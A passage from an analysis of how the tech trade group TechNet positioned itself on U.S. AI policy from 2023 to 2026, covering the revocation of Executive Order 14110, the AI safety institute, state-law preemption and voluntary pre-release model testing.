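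Some of Biden's program was likely to survive this review. The AI safety institute, a body within NIST that tests advanced models, did not depend on the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that Commerce had created the institute under its long-standing powers, though it announced the institute the day after Biden signed the order. The advocacy group also expected existing projects in the National AI Research Resource pilot to continue. Commerce's unfinished rules on large models and cloud providers were at greater risk because Trump had frozen pending regulations.

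TechNet therefore had less reason to defend the order than Moore's praise in 2023 might suggest. Agencies had already carried out much of what she liked, and the revocation mainly freed companies from a duty she had never mentioned.

### The letter to David Sacks

After the 2024 election, TechNet congratulated Trump and offered to work with him on AI and other subjects. In a letter dated December 18 to David Sacks, whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, TechNet (2024) set out a "roadmap" for AI policy. Moore did not name Executive Order 14110 in the letter or ask for its repeal, although Trump's plan to rescind it was public.

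Her first request was that Trump make the AI safety institute, "or similar non-regulatory entity," permanent. She argued that other countries, including China, were founding their own institutes and would write the international standards for AI if the United States let them. American companies might then have to meet foreign requirements to sell abroad. She wanted the institute to be well funded, focus on measurement science, and pay particular attention to national security. TechNet had also welcomed the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of such institutes.

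The request was popular in the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 groups that wanted Congress to authorize the institute, with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon among its supporters. But the request does not amount to a defense of Biden's order, because a company could want government scientists to test models and still be glad to see the end of mandatory reports to Commerce.

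In a section of the letter headed "Prevent Overregulation," Moore also warned of "significant compliance burdens." She was writing about the states, not Biden. TechNet had tracked more than 482 state AI bills in 2024. She worried that companies selling across state lines would spend money on lawyers instead of new products, and that small businesses would suffer most. Her complaint about Washington was that AI had "outpaced federal regulatory frameworks," which left a gap for the states to fill. She asked for "full federal preemption" of state AI laws.

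Moore came closer to criticizing Biden's program when she asked Trump to "remove unnecessary bureaucracy" from agencies' adoption of AI. TechNet had objected a year earlier to parts of the OMB guidance that governed this adoption. But Moore did not name the guidance, and she could have meant other bureaucracy, such as slow purchasing rules.

Much of the rest would have been familiar to Biden's officials. Moore asked for more spending on training, easier visas for skilled workers, and passage of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. She tailored the pitch to its reader by quoting Trump's remark that foreign graduates of American colleges should automatically get a green card. In October 2023 she had credited Biden's administration with "a really good foundation" for AI policy, and now she credited Trump's 2019 executive order on AI with a "vital foundation."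 Such flattery is ordinary for a lobbyist, and the two compliments don't necessarily conflict. Givens told the Inquirer that Biden's order had built on themes from Trump's first term.

### January 2025

The press releases that TechNet listed from January 8 to February 26, 2025 include nothing on the revocation or on Trump's order of January 23. TechNet did address other federal policy in this period. On January 13 it released a statement from Moore on a new Biden rule restricting exports of AI chips. Three days later it announced a lawsuit against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau over the bureau's claim to authority over financial technology companies. On January 22, two days after the revocation, it announced three new members. Its next listed statement on AI came on February 11, when a release from TechNet (2025) quoted Moore on "many encouraging developments" at an AI summit in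 Paris.

A list of press releases cannot prove that TechNet stayed silent, because Moore could have welcomed or regretted the revocation in an interview, on social media, in testimony or in a private meeting. But no endorsement of the revocation has come to light, in clear contrast with October 2023, when TechNet had a statement ready before Biden signed the order.

NetChoice, the trade group that had attacked the order as red tape the day it was signed, praised the repeal. Quartz quoted NetChoice's chief executive, Steve DelBianco, as saying that by repealing Biden's "restrictive rules on energy production and AI development," Trump was keeping America dominant in technology. NetChoice could say this without contradicting itself, but if Moore had praised the repeal, she would have had to explain why an order she had said would strengthen American leadership now needed to go. Defending the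 order would have annoyed an administration from which TechNet wanted a lot.

That is a guess at her motives, but others in the industry also avoided the question. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale, was in Washington for the inauguration and optimistic about Trump. He told the Inquirer that Biden's order "had a lot in it" and that he strongly agreed with some parts, but he would not say which parts were harmful.

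### Support for Trump's AI Action Plan

TechNet had another chance to criticize Biden's approach when the government asked for ideas for the action plan. In its March 11 reply, TechNet (2025) again praised Trump's 2019 order without mentioning Biden's. Moore repeated several points from 2023, including that existing laws already cover much of the harm people can do with AI and that any new rules should be modeled on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

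In March 2025, Moore was more open than before to requirements for the most powerful models. TechNet's 2023 framework had tied new disclosure rules to high-risk applications, but she now supported "narrowly tailored requirements" based on research into what advanced models can do in areas of national security. She then partly took this back by saying that oversight should apply only to "high-risk applications that lack existing regulatory structure." This left the same gap as TechNet's 2023 test. A model sold only for writing emails could be among those "most likely to present significant national security risks" and still have no high-risk application for a rule to cover. Moore did not say how such a model should be treated.

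She also proposed that companies and the government voluntarily share what they learned about national security threats, with access "where appropriate." In return, TechNet wanted federal guardrails that would preempt restrictive state laws.

Trump's officials published the AI Action Plan on July 23. TechNet said that it "strongly supports" the plan and that the plan included many of its recommendations. This is the closest TechNet came to endorsing the revocation. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists rescinding Executive Order 14110 among Trump's steps against red tape and says that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime."

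Moore listed "removing regulatory barriers to innovation" among the plan's virtues, and the plan's section on that subject contains the sentence about Biden's order. She did not distance TechNet from that sentence, though readers who took her 2023 statement at face value might have expected her to.

Still, Moore could support Trump's plan without agreeing with its sentence about the revocation. That sentence describes something Trump had already done, while the proposals that follow concern other matters, such as reviewing existing regulations and withholding some AI funds from states with burdensome laws. Moore's welcome for Biden's order in 2023 did not make her a supporter of its reporting duty, and her 2025 statement should be read the same way. The plan also kept things that TechNet had liked under Biden. It called for officials to build on the National AI Research Resource pilot and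 formalize a council of agencies' chief AI officers, and it gave several testing jobs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the AI safety institute. TechNet was clearly comfortable with the policy that followed the revocation, but that does not establish that it had wanted the revocation.

### Federal rules and state laws

That fall, Trump's science office asked which federal rules were holding AI back. Moore replied for TechNet on October 27 with the sixteen-page *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She objected, for example, to applying truck drivers' rest requirements to trucks that drive themselves. She did not mention Biden's order. It had been revoked nine months earlier, so she had no practical reason to bring it up.

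Moore did, however, criticize how Biden's Commerce Department had defined advanced models in an export rule. In her account, the rule defined them mainly by "model size, parameter count, or training compute." She said such a definition would catch low-risk research and drive some of it overseas. Section 4.2 of Biden's order had also relied on training compute, so this is the closest TechNet is known to have come to criticizing the order's threshold. But she also suggested that Commerce consider "compute capacity," along with what a model can do and who will use it, so she was evidently objecting to relying on size alone.

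Moore also wanted to give companies a legal incentive to follow NIST's voluntary framework. Regulators would presume that a company following it had met key obligations under existing law, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbor. The public benefit would depend on how demanding the framework was and whether anyone checked that companies followed it.

Moore repeated a request from March for a moratorium on state legislation about developing the most advanced models until national standards existed. She would leave states some room to address high-risk consumer uses that no existing rule covered. This request was narrower than the "full" preemption she had requested in the letter to Sacks. TechNet also applauded an agreement between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn to pause state laws on model development. In September, it had thanked Cruz for his own AI framework.

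Trump tried to curb state AI laws himself on December 11, 2025, with an order that TechNet welcomed. The law firm Goodwin (2025) doubted that he could achieve by executive action what he had failed to get from Congress. Moore seems to have recognized this problem, since her statement for TechNet called the order "an important step" but said that Congress also needed to act and that states would still have "a vital role." In March 2026, when Trump sent Congress a framework for legislation, TechNet reported growing agreement among lawmakers that a federal framework was "essential."

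### Voluntary testing in 2026

With section 4.2, Biden had tried to let officials learn what a powerful model can do before the public gets it, and the government returned to that problem in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2, Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before deployment. He had pulled an earlier version of the order over worries about competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

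In his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order partly a "rehash" of proposals from Biden's. The two orders do have similar purposes, but they work differently. Biden's required companies to report their own test results but did not ask for the models, while Trump's framework would let officials examine the models if the developer agreed. The administration did not credit Biden. In its fact sheet on the new order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House again boasted of eliminating his "overreaching and harmful AI policies."

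TechNet applauded the June order as "collaborative" and "innovation-driven." Moore praised its support for cybersecurity and for the secure deployment of advanced models but did not mention the 30-day review. She had also not mentioned the reporting requirement in 2023. The omission is easier to explain this time because TechNet had itself proposed voluntary access the year before, as one half of a proposed deal on state laws.

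On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The signers included the chief executives of Google and Meta, which were both TechNet members in 2023.

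No TechNet response to the order or the accord is known. The accord's signers agreed that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which bears on TechNet's old objection to mandatory outside audits. If large developers hire outside auditors voluntarily, they will help create the experienced profession that TechNet said was missing in 2023. TechNet would then find it harder to argue that a legal requirement was premature.

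### What stayed and what changed

TechNet kept most of its 2023 positions but pressed some of them harder and changed how it argued for others.

| Subject | 2023 | From December 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | Promote NIST's voluntary framework; the institute did not yet exist | Make the institute permanent and non-regulatory; later, "empower" CAISI to lead on international standards |
| Audits | No mandatory outside audits yet | Use internal audits; reward companies that volunteer for testing |
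| State laws | One consistent federal approach | Federal preemption and a moratorium on state laws about developing the most advanced models |
| Bias | No new rules where civil rights laws already apply | Tax breaks or grants for tools that detect and reduce bias |
| Research funding | Authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource | Pass the CREATE AI Act; fund research infrastructure and federal laboratories |
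| Immigration | A new visa for foreign science and technology graduates | Broader skilled-worker visas and green cards for graduates in December 2024; no such request in the March or October 2025 letters |

In TechNet's March letter, Moore asked for money for tools to reduce bias, without saying which kind. That request could fit Trump's call for AI free from "ideological bias," although his officials also told NIST in the action plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Elsewhere in the letter, Moore wrote of "unfair bias" and errors that make a system less reliable, which is closer to what Biden's officials had meant. Like TechNet's position in 2023, her proposal would encourage companies to deal with bias without creating a new legal duty.

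TechNet continued to emphasize research and training, and it has also backed a package of federal bills on AI education, workforce training, data and energy. Only immigration dropped out of its main AI requests. The omission means little in October 2025, when the government had asked about regulations. It is more surprising in March, because Moore wrote at length about the shortage of technical talent and proposed to fix it with better schooling and training for Americans. She may have judged that Trump would not agree to a request for more foreign workers, or TechNet may have pursued visas separately.
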